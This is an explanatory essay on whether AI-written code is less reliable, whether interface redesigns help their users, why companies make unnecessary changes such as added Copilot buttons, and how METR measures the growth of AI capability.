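Surveys suggest that using AI to write code has made software less stable. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, based on a survey from June and July 2025, reports that 95% of respondents relied on AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. Google Cloud's (2025) summary of the findings links AI use to less stable software delivery, especially where teams lack strong automated tests. *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 78% of 200 American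 technology decision-makers told New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that incidents had increased once AI-generated code went live. But a team that releases twice as many changes will have more incidents even if each change is as safe as before.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted failures per change instead. Kraishan took 37,623 changes proposed to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025 and checked whether anyone had undone the accepted ones within 90 days. Developers undid 11.5% of the accepted changes written by people, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. The rates for three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. However, users may have given agents easier tasks. More than half of the AI changes in this comparison also came from outside the 810 projects that supplied the human changes,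 and developers there may undo changes more or less often. The agents were much weaker than today's.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed whole projects instead of single changes. They matched projects that started using agents with similar ones that hadn't, and compared how much each group changed afterwards. The adopters' code triggered about 18% more warnings from automated checks than it would have without agents, and was about 39% more complex. Agents may not have caused all of this, since complexity in some projects was already rising unusually fast two months before adoption. Agarwal and colleagues measured how hard the code is to maintain, not how often it fails. Their results are compatible with Kraishan's, because the damage Parnas described builds up over years and would hardly show within 90 days.

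In the most direct comparison, Shafique and colleagues gave random input to the human-written and AI-written versions of their ten Linux programs and recorded crashes and hangs. The AI versions, which the agents wrote with Claude Opus 4.8, were typically at least as reliable. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to get stuck in endless loops. Some were also much shorter. The AI version of `cat`, which prints files, has 439 lines of code, compared with 1,583 in the original. The AI version of `less`, however, is slightly longer than the original.

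Testing with random input can reveal crashes, but not whether a program does its job. The AI-written version of make, a tool that assembles large programs from their source code, passed all the tests the agents had written and more than 20 rounds of review, but it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and the repairs took about another week. The human-written make had already been through decades of such use, and the lessons from it are easy to lose when a new version replaces an old one.

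## Do redesigned interfaces work better for the people who use them?

A program can work exactly as its makers intended and still slow its users down, because a new layout makes them relearn where everything is. In December 2018 WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites, introduced a new text editor called Gutenberg. Dedoimedo's *Winds of change* (2019), an angry blog post from about six weeks later, reports that preparing a typical article took 45 minutes in the new editor, compared with 15 in the old one. By then Gutenberg had about 3,700 reviews, with an average rating of 2.1 out of 5.

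Gutenberg may be a worse editor, or its users may still be learning it. Someone who has used one editor for years is fast partly because of practice, and would be slow at first even in a better one. Reviews can't show which is true, because people complain in much the same way in both cases.

Researchers can determine whether a redesign is worse or just unfamiliar by timing experienced users on the same tasks in both versions, then timing them again some months later. If users are slower with the new version at first but catch up, they were relearning. If they are still slower after months of daily use, the new version is a worse design for those tasks. Testing people who have used neither version also helps, because a design can be easy to learn and still be slow for someone who knows it well.

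### How long a better design takes to pay off

Suppose that a redesign cuts a task from 10 seconds to 8, and that someone does the task 20 times a day. The new version saves 40 seconds a day. If relearning costs 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, the user breaks even after

1,800 ÷ (20 × 2) = 45 days

If the company replaces a redesigned interface after 30 days, a user who spent 30 minutes learning it and saved 20 minutes by using it would have been 10 minutes better off skipping that version. The user has to learn the next version either way.

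The result depends heavily on how often people do the task. Someone who does it twice a day needs 450 days to break even, which is longer than the year between major versions of a phone's operating system. So the same redesign can help an office worker who uses a program all day but waste the time of someone who opens it once a week.

The calculation also holds only if the new version is faster after relearning. The American telephone company NYNEX tested this before it bought new workstations for its operators, who handled calls such as collect and calling-card calls. *The Precis of Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1992) describes the trial. For four months, 24 experienced operators used the new workstation, each paired with an operator who kept the old one, worked the same shift and had been about equally fast before the trial.

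In a sample of 78,240 calls, operators using the new workstation took 0.8 seconds (4%) longer per call. That would have cost NYNEX $2.4 million a year. The manufacturer had predicted its workstation would be 2 seconds faster, and many people at first assumed something had gone wrong with the trial. But the gap didn't shrink over the four months, so relearning can't explain it.

Gray and colleagues found the cause by drawing up a timetable of everything an operator does during a call. Many of these actions overlap, so an action lengthens the call only if something else has to wait for it. In one type of call, the new workstation removed two keystrokes from the beginning, when the operator was still talking to the customer and had time to spare. It added one near the end, where the call couldn't finish without it, so the call took longer even though the operator pressed fewer keys. The researchers'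 model predicted that the new workstation would be 3% slower, although they had never watched anyone use it.

According to *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* (1995), a chapter on the same trial, everyone who had used the new workstation preferred it. These operators had volunteered, which may have made them more favourable. Still, if people can prefer a slower tool, their praise is no more reliable than their complaints as evidence of its speed.

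### Buttons that don't look like buttons

In the early 2010s many designers adopted flat design, which removes shadows, shine and other signs of depth. Buttons used to look raised, and links were blue and underlined. In the flattest designs, a link can look exactly like the text around it.

In 2017, the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group took nine pages from real websites and made two versions of each, which differed only in how clearly they marked the things people could click. Each of the 71 participants saw one version of every page and looked for a particular link, tab or button while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People spent 22% longer on the weakly marked pages, and their eyes stopped on 25% more places.

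On a jewellery site, participants had to find the pearls. With a blue, underlined link, 25 of 29 people looked at the heading and then moved down to the link below it. When the link looked like ordinary text, only 12 of 24 did. Nine never looked at the link, because they thought they could click on the heading.

Flat pages probably slow a whole task by less than 22%, since someone buying shoes spends much of the time reading and comparing. But the test ended when participants said they had found the target, so it didn't count time lost to clicking on the wrong thing. Not every flat page did badly. On three of the nine pages, people looked in nearly the same places in both versions. One of these had links in a contrasting colour without underlining, and the other two had little text, a conventional layout and targets that stood out.

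This was a test of first impressions, so it can't show whether the difficulty fades with practice. Meyer (2015), in *Long-Term Exposure to Flat Design*, argues that it doesn't, because people who keep meeting unmarked buttons get into the habit of hovering and clicking uncertainly. That is plausible for unfamiliar pages, but on a page they use every day, people will learn where the button is, however flat it looks.

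### Touchscreens in cars

Drivers can't look away from the road for long to find a button. *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds* (2022), by the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare, compared eleven new cars with a 2005 Volvo V70, which has buttons and no touchscreen. After getting to know each car, drivers took it to 110 km/h on an airfield and did four sets of tasks, such as turning on the heated seat and defroster, finding a radio station and resetting the trip computer.

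| Car | Time for all tasks (seconds) | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo V70 (2005) | 10.0 | 306 |
| Dacia Sandero | 13.5 | 413 |
| Volvo C40 | 13.7 | 419 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 23.5 | 718 |
| Volkswagen ID.3 | 25.7 | 785 |
| BMW iX | 30.4 | 929 |
| MG Marvel R | 44.9 | 1,372 |

The median for all eleven new cars was 25.1 seconds, two and a half times as long as in the old Volvo. Because the old Volvo was the only car in the test without a touchscreen, the result may partly reflect how good its dashboard was. The differences between the new cars are also larger than the gap between the old Volvo and the best of them. The Sandero and the C40 both have touchscreens, but Vi Bilägare notes that their makers didn't overload them with features, so much of the delay in the other cars probably comes from complicated menus. The ID.3's touch-sensitive climate controls also had no lighting,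 so drivers couldn't see them at night.

Carmakers moved from buttons to touchscreens because designers wanted a clean dashboard, a screen costs less than developing and stocking many separate buttons, and the manufacturer can update it later. But a driver can find a button by touch, which is hard to do on smooth glass even after years of practice.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now gives points for physical controls. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a physical control must move when the driver presses it and be easy to find by feel, with little or no looking. Carmakers need such controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, gear selector, emergency call, wipers and full beam, and for setting the speed of cruise control. They may put the volume and temperature controls on a screen if these are always there and large enough, normally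 at least 10 by 10 millimetres.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) overstated the effect of these rules when it wrote in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that carmakers must provide physical controls to get a top rating. The functions that require physical controls are worth 2.5 points out of 100 in one of the rating's four parts. According to Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car needs 60 points in that part for five stars in 2026, 70 in 2027 and 80 after that. A car with none of these buttons can still get five stars if it does well elsewhere. The rules may still influence designs, especially since Australia and New Zealand's rating programme is also asking for buttons (Haghani, *Yes, those big touchscreens in cars are dangerous*, 2026).

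### Four unpopular redesigns

Microsoft's Office 2007 replaced most of the menus and toolbars in Word, Excel and PowerPoint with the ribbon, a wide strip of buttons under a row of tabs. Word had accumulated about thirty toolbars, and customers kept asking for features it already had. Experienced users had to relearn where the commands were, and their books and handwritten notes went out of date. Support staff could no longer tell a caller to open the Format menu and choose Paragraph.

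Microsoft kept the ribbon but left many old keyboard shortcuts working, published guides to where the old commands had gone, and, from Office 2010 onwards, let users rearrange the tabs. The ribbon is now almost twenty years old, so if it saves regular users even a second or two per task, they have long since made up the time they spent relearning it. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because new users' success in finding a command is weak evidence of how fast an expert can use it.

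In Windows 8 (2012), Microsoft removed the Start button and replaced the Start menu with a full screen of large tiles, which suited tablets. Most people still used a mouse and keyboard, and they lost the visible button they had used to open programs since 1995. Microsoft brought the button back in 2013 and the menu in 2015, so people who had learned to use the tiles had to learn a third arrangement. Dedoimedo takes the reversal as proof that people reject a change when it gets in the way of something they need, but Microsoft took nearly three years to restore the menu.

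In May 2024 Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, replaced the app that controls them. The new app had no sleep timer, users couldn't edit the song queue, and blind customers found that it worked badly with screen readers. The need to relearn the app can't explain complaints like these, because practice doesn't restore missing features. Sonos apologised, restored the features over the following months and estimated that repairs would cost $20 million to $30 million. It considered bringing back the old app but decided that this would cause more problems, because it had also changed the software on its speakers and servers. Its chief executive left in January 2025.

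Apple (2025) promised that its new design, Liquid Glass, would bring "greater focus to content". The design made buttons, menus and icons translucent and reached iPhones that September. Budiu (2025), in *Liquid Glass Is Cracked*, a review for Nielsen Norman Group, objected that it put text on top of other text and that controls moved and changed shape for no useful reason. Lovejoy (2026), in *iOS 27 fixes Liquid Glass, and not just with a slider*, liked the idea but agreed that the first version was very bad because overlapping text was so hard to read.

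These are opinions, and a timed test would be better evidence. But relearning probably doesn't explain this complaint either, since practice doesn't make faint text clearer. Jakob Nielsen, who co-founded the consultancy, told Fast Company that many people with disabilities would probably turn the effect off. He was more worried about people with poor eyesight or slight cognitive impairments, who may not think of themselves as disabled.

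Apple first added a setting that made the glass less transparent. In *WWDC26* (2026), it then announced a slider that runs from "ultra-clear to fully tinted", which came out in September 2026. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had hoped to release the slider a year earlier, but it wasn't ready. On the Mac, Apple brought back uniform toolbars, sidebars that reach the edge of the window and coloured sidebar icons, describing them as parts of the design that users had "always loved".

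### Redesigns that helped

These four cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often redesigns fail. People tend to forget the successful ones. Many early cash machines gave out the money before returning the card, and customers left without the card because they already had what they came for. Banks changed the machines so that customers had to take the card before they could get the money. Nobody needed training, and far fewer people lost their cards.

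A redesign can also be worth a lot of relearning. Each key on a phone's number pad stood for three or four letters, so writing "hello" without predictive text took 13 key presses, compared with five on a touchscreen keyboard. Practised users of the number pad lost the ability to type without looking, but almost everyone who sends long messages has benefited.

Nielsen Norman Group's experiment is also evidence in favour of redesign if the comparison is reversed. For some of the nine pages, the researchers started with a real website's flat design and added clearer markings. If moving from strong to weak markings adds 22% to the search time, moving from weak to strong cuts it by about 18% (1 − 1/1.22 ≈ 0.18).

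Defenders of unpopular redesigns also make the more general argument that long-time users are biased judges. They have to relearn the interface, while people who start next year won't have to and can't yet give an opinion. Long-time users are also the people who coped with the old design, and those who found it too difficult may have given up years ago.

The strength of this argument depends on how many newcomers there are. Suppose a program has 900 experienced users and gains 100 new ones a year. If each experienced user spends 30 minutes relearning the interface, they spend 450 hours in total. If the redesign saves each newcomer an hour of learning, it saves 100 hours a year and takes four and a half years to make up for the relearning. With 100 experienced users and 900 newcomers a year, relearning takes 50 hours, and the redesign makes up for it in about three weeks.

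Office in 2007 was much closer to the first case, since most of its users already knew the old menus. People also save learning time only once. Someone who uses a program for ten years is a beginner for a few weeks, and NYNEX's trial showed that a carefully designed new tool can be slower for experts every day after that.

A company can avoid part of the conflict by letting people choose. WordPress offered its old editor as a free add-on, so experienced users could keep it while newcomers started with the new editor, Gutenberg. By January 2019 people had downloaded the old editor more than two million times. But somebody then has to maintain both editors.

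## When is an innovation unnecessary, and why is it made anyway?

WordPress's decision to keep its old editor available suggests a test for any change. If people could keep the old version at the same price, would those who knew both versions well choose the new one, after counting the cost of switching? If not, the change is an unnecessary innovation: its makers offer it as progress, but it leaves its users no better off. A change passes the test for a particular user when

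value of new version − value of old version > cost of switching

Suppose someone values a year's use of a program at $100 and a year's use of the next version at $110, but needs $15 worth of time to learn the new version. If another version arrives a year later, upgrading leaves this person $5 worse off, even though the new version is better. A newcomer, who has to learn one version or the other, gains the full $10. A change can therefore be unnecessary for some people and worthwhile for others, and the important question is how many would choose it.

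Changes can fail the test in different ways. Swapping two buttons is useless, and users lose only the time they spend relearning. Removing the sleep timer, as Sonos did, is harmful because users are still worse off after learning the new app. Other changes are mainly redistributive: one group gains what another loses. If a news app makes room for larger advertisements, its readers lose and its publisher gains, so complaints may not persuade the publisher to reverse the change.

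The test covers only effects on the user. A security update can fail it by slowing down someone's computer with no benefit they notice, yet still be worth making because it stops criminals from using that computer to attack others.

### The pro-innovation bias

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and products spread, thought his field had skipped this question. Most researchers assumed that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without changing it. Rogers called this the pro-innovation bias.

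He traced it partly to the field's early history. One of its founding studies, from 1943, was about hybrid maize, which was profitable for every Iowa farmer in the sample. Few later innovations were as clearly worth adopting. Organisations that promoted innovations also paid for much of the research. Products that spread also leave researchers far more records to study than products that people reject.

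Rogers's most serious example is bottle feeding. In the 1960s and 1970s, companies advertised infant formula to poor mothers in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and in many countries the share of bottle-fed babies rose from 5% to more than 50%. Formula works well for families that have clean water and enough money to buy as much as they need. Many of these families lacked one or both, and babies became ill or died. Anyone who judged formula by its rate of adoption would have considered it a great success.

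### Wanting a feature and using it

The test relies on people who know both versions because buyers are often wrong about what they will like. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust showed this in 2005 with three studies of what they called feature fatigue. According to CBS News, groups of 130 to 190 undergraduates rated digital video and audio players with different numbers of features.

The students expected extra features to make a player harder to use, but most preferred the players with more features. AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue*, a summary of the research, notes that this was true of experts as well as novices. When students could put together their own player, most gave it many features. Using the players changed their preferences. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006) reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features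 when they chose from descriptions, but 56% of those who had tried a player preferred a simpler one.

But 44% wanted the most features after trying them, so the full model wasn't a mistake for everyone. The students also used simulated players, and only for a short time. People notice within minutes that a product is confusing, but may not need a particular feature for months, so a short trial probably exaggerates the regret.

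Research using a computer game measured performance as well as opinion. In *Biases in Valuation vs. Usage of Innovative Product Features*, players paid a high price for a version with new controls and then made little use of them. *Prior Valuation Bias*, an earlier account of the research, reports that they gave up on the controls too soon and scored lower than people who had kept the old version or had never been offered the new one. Part of the gap may reflect who chose to upgrade, but the upgrade clearly didn't give buyers the scores they had paid for.

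Thompson and colleagues also worked out that the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers is higher than the number that brings the most customers back, so a company that cares mainly about this year's sales will add too many. Some companies have noticed this problem. CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue* reports that Mercedes-Benz decided to remove more than 600 electronic functions from its cars. One of them stored the driver's seat position in the car key, so people who borrowed their spouse's key got their spouse's seat position.

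Some buyers benefit from features they never use. AcaWiki's *The Social Utility of Feature Creep* describes experiments in which people found feature-rich products more attractive when they expected others to judge their choice, even if they had already found those products harder to use. Owning one made them look technologically skilled. But part of this benefit comes at other buyers' expense, because if everyone buys the advanced model, nobody looks more skilled than anyone else.

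### How often new ideas work

Companies can do better than ask people what they want. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, records what both groups do, and compares them on a chosen measure, such as the share who buy something. Ron Kohavi, who led this kind of testing at Microsoft, has collected companies' estimates of how many of their ideas really improve the measure they were meant to improve. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give these figures:

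| Company | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column follows from the success rate. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements. A typical test detects 80% of real improvements, so 80 of them show up as successes. Chance also makes about 2.5% of the other 900 look like successes, which adds 22.5 false ones. The share of apparent successes that are false is

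22.5 ÷ (80 + 22.5) ≈ 22%

So even a company that tests everything and releases only the winners will release some changes that do nothing.

Kohavi and colleagues warn that the companies may count success differently and that nobody knows the true rates. The figures also describe ideas rather than releases. A company that tests its ideas can drop the failures before most users see them, and Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 tests a year, according to *Power Analysis Is Essential* (Kohavi et al., 2026). Without tests, the failures are released too. In Kohavi's earlier figures from Microsoft, about a third of ideas improved their measure, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse, so without testing, Microsoft would have harmed its own goals about as often as it helped them.

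A successful test still doesn't show that users are better off, because the company chooses what to measure. Kohavi has described a bug that made Bing return very poor results during a test. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. By those two measures, the bug was a large improvement. Kohavi recommends measures that reflect users' long-term interests, such as how often they come back, but people who can't easily leave will come back to a worse service too.

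Averages can also hide serious harm. If a new design makes shopping slightly easier for 99% of customers but impossible for the 1% who use a screen reader, total purchases may well go up.

### Why companies make changes that users don't need

Tim Bray, a software engineer who has worked at Google and Amazon, blames unnecessary changes on the way companies reward product managers, the people who decide what a product should do. In 2021 he wrote that none of them has ever proposed leaving a product alone because it works well, since nobody gets promoted for that. He also thinks they don't count the time users spend relearning a product. If each of an app's 10 million users spends ten minutes relearning it, the total is about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work.

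Bray's evidence is mostly a handful of apps that got worse for him and his family. He also says that while working at Amazon's cloud computing business, he never saw a major release that customers thought had broken the product. Product managers there presumably wanted promotions too, so promotions can't be the whole explanation. Bray thinks the cloud business avoided the problem because it had far fewer customers and its managers could discuss changes with them in advance. One product manager replied to Bray that managers have many more ideas than they can build, and that they build the ones that suit their employers and advertisers.

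Planned obsolescence is another cause. Makers of long-lasting products compete with the products they have already sold. In the 1920s the leading makers of light bulbs formed a cartel and fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer than 1,000 hours, although many earlier bulbs had lasted 1,500 hours or more. The cartel had a partial defence, because a longer-lasting bulb of that type gives less light for the same electricity.

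To sell to existing customers again, software companies that charge only once for a program have to convince them that their copy is out of date, or stop maintaining it. According to an essay in Project Syndicate, marketers present endless new versions of word processors and phone apps as progress, though most bring little improvement. Subscriptions weaken this motive, since customers keep paying whether or not there is a new version. But they also make it easier to impose a change, because customers usually can't keep the old version when the company replaces it.

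Cory Doctorow's theory of enshittification explains why a company may profit from making its service worse. Suppose leaving a social network would cost someone $60 in lost contacts, lost photos and time, and a rival is otherwise just as good. The owner can add advertisements that make the service $50 a year worse for that person, who will still be slightly better off staying this year. Doctorow says owners first take value from users and pass some of it on to advertisers and sellers. Once these businesses are locked in too, the owners take that value back for themselves. He argues this happens because competitors, regulators, the owners' own employees and tools such as ad blockers restrain owners less than they used to, not because owners have become greedier.

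The last cause applies even to honest companies whose customers are free to leave. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for a theory of economic growth in which new products keep replacing old ones. In their model, an innovator takes over the previous leader's profits, which economists call business stealing.

Suppose a product earns its maker $10 million a year. A rival develops a version that is worth $1 million a year more to users, sells it at the same price and wins all the customers. The rival now earns the $10 million, until somebody replaces its product in turn. If the yearly interest rate is r and the yearly chance of being replaced is λ, the innovation is worth

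profit ÷ (r + λ)

to the rival. With r at 5% and λ at 20%, that is $10 million ÷ 0.25, or $40 million. The $10 million a year isn't a gain to society, because the old maker has lost it. Society gains only the $1 million a year of extra value to users. If later products keep the improvement, this gain lasts indefinitely and is worth $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million. The rival would therefore be willing to spend up to $40 million on an improvement that is worth half as much.

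In the same example, private companies would instead invest too little if the improvement were worth $5 million a year to users. Society would gain $100 million, but the rival would still spend no more than $40 million. Business stealing encourages companies to spend too much mainly on small improvements, and Aghion and Howitt (1990), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, also conclude that innovations in an unregulated market tend to be too small. Their model leaves out the time users spend relearning, and including it would make small improvements look even worse.

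### AI features that nobody asked for

From 2023 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to more and more parts of Windows and Office, but in 2026 it began removing some of the buttons. In April, *从记事本、截图工具开始，微软删除 Windows 11 中的 Copilot 按钮* (青小蛙, 2026) reported that test versions of Notepad and the Snipping Tool no longer had Copilot buttons, after Microsoft publicly pledged to improve the quality of Windows. Microsoft next planned to remove the Copilot shortcut from the chat list in Teams, its program for workplace messages and meetings. That shortcut had opened only a stripped-down Copilot, according to *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list* (Endicott, 2026).

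The next removal covered eight Copilot commands that appear when someone right-clicks a OneDrive file, one that Microsoft also stores online. Tamindir's *Microsoft Copilot'u Windows 11'de Bir Yerden Daha Kaldırıyor* (2026) gave its starting date as mid-November and said a ninth command, "Ask Copilot", would stay.

These buttons probably fail the test for most people. People who never used them had a longer menu to read, and people who did can still reach the same functions elsewhere (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*). But the withdrawals are much weaker evidence about whether people want AI. Most of the software workers in Google's 2025 survey used it at work, and Microsoft said at a trade fair in September that it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*).

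Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, came closer to a real test. Microsoft added Copilot to its plans for individuals and families and raised their prices. In Australia, the yearly price of a personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. Subscribers could choose a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which is almost exactly the choice the test requires. But Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers only that they could pay more or cancel, and that subscribers found out about the Classic plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds to people who switched to the Classic plan.

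The share of informed subscribers who choose the Classic plan would be good evidence of what Copilot is worth to them. The number of people who have Copilot is very poor evidence, because many of them didn't know they could refuse it. Usage figures for an AI feature are better, but they also need care if the company has put its button where people used to find something else.

### When waste is the price of search

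The best defence of unnecessary innovation is that nobody can identify it in advance. The test requires people who know both versions well, and before a release there are hardly any. Even experts guess badly. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes an idea from 2012 for changing how Bing displayed the headlines of advertisements. It needed only a few days of work, but managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. In the test, revenue rose by 12% without any harm to Bing's main measures of user experience. A company that built only what its managers were confident about would have missed it.

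This defence is strong, and the success rates in the table support it. If nine out of ten ideas fail at Netflix and Booking.com, which have tested ideas for years, a company whose ideas never failed would hardly be trying anything new. But while the defence justifies trying an idea, it doesn't justify keeping one that has failed.

Suppose that one change in ten is worth $100 to each user and that each of the other nine costs each user $12. If users can decline a change, or the company withdraws its failures quickly, they get nearly the whole $100. If they have to accept all ten, they lose

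9 × $12 − $100 = $8

each. The ideas are the same in both cases, and so is the company's skill at choosing them. Whether users gain or lose depends on whether they can say no.

A company also learns less from a change when users can't decline it. If users can keep the old version, the company can count those who do and see how many the change has failed. Without that choice, people who dislike the new version use it anyway, and the usage figures don't distinguish them from people who like it.

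The defence doesn't apply to changes that a company makes to take money or time from locked-in users, because the company isn't searching for something useful. A successful test only confirms that the change takes the users' money or time.

Letting people keep the old version of a product also takes work, because somebody has to maintain it and keep it secure. But many changes can be made optional without a second version. Microsoft could have let people hide the eight Copilot commands when it first added them, and counted how many did.

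## Has measured AI capability risen steadily so far?

AI capability has risen on almost every broad measure that researchers have kept, but not at a constant rate. The pace has changed at different times for different measures and companies. Funding for AI research has been much less steady than progress in the technology.

### Two AI winters

Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. The first came in the 1970s, after researchers had spent years promising more than their programs could do. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. American agencies also largely stopped funding research on machine translation after a committee reported in 1966 that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators.

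In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's research council, arguing that AI methods worked on toy problems but broke down on realistic ones. For example, a program choosing among ten options at each step has 1,000 sequences to check after three steps and 10 billion after ten. Britain then ended most of its support for AI research, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, made deep cuts too.

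Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from specialists. One of them chose the parts for customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and saved the company millions of dollars a year. But the rules needed constant maintenance, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. Many expert systems ran on computers built specially for the programming language Lisp. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and just as fast. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan's ten-year project to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

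Chess programs kept improving through both AI winters. In 1967 the best of them played like a modest club player. Belle reached master strength in 1983, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Speech recognition improved once researchers replaced handwritten rules with statistics. In 1989 a team at Bell Labs trained a neural network, a forerunner of today's language models, to read handwritten postcodes.

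AI funding fell sharply twice in these decades, but the strength of chess programs had no similar drop. Chess is one narrow skill, though, and nobody could plot general ability until a single program could attempt many kinds of task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR first has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody has completed it. METR then runs each model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds.

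Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of one hour and b = 1, the chance of success is 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with an hour's work, since it fails half the time.

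METR repeats this for each model, plots the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, includes these estimates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 |
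| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 |

From the first model to the last, the horizon doubled about six and a half times in 32 months, or once every five months on average. But it hardly moved in the first 14 months, then grew 12-fold in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, doubling every two and a half months. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every five months.

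Some of this unevenness is noise. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, partly because METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. Differences between neighbouring models are therefore weak evidence of a change in pace, which is why METR fits its line through many models.

### Is the doubling time getting shorter?

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the January 2026 revision, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling times, before and after, were:

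| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The three doubling times in each column get shorter as the starting date gets later, which is evidence that progress sped up. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, they would be about the same. The last row is based on less evidence than the others because fewer models have come out since 2024.

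The two columns also differ partly because METR changed its tasks. With the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Someone who saw only the headline figures, seven months and then 131 days, could easily mistake the effect of new tasks and a later starting date for a sudden jump in AI progress.

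METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. By then the doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly tenfold growth a year. That is about half the original seven months, but no shorter than the January figures for models since 2024, so there is no sign in these figures of a further speed-up during 2026.

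Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons they come from. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

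Some doublings may also be harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the doublings since early 2025 represent more progress than the earlier ones, and the time horizon understates how much AI progress has sped up.

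The November update also included tasks that require judgement, which are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving at this too, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

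### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't cover many years of progress, because a test that GPT-3.5 could partly pass is too easy for current models, and GPT-3.5 would have scored close to zero on a test that challenges them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one ability score for each model.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In the version Epoch used for a similar index of mathematical ability, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

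p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

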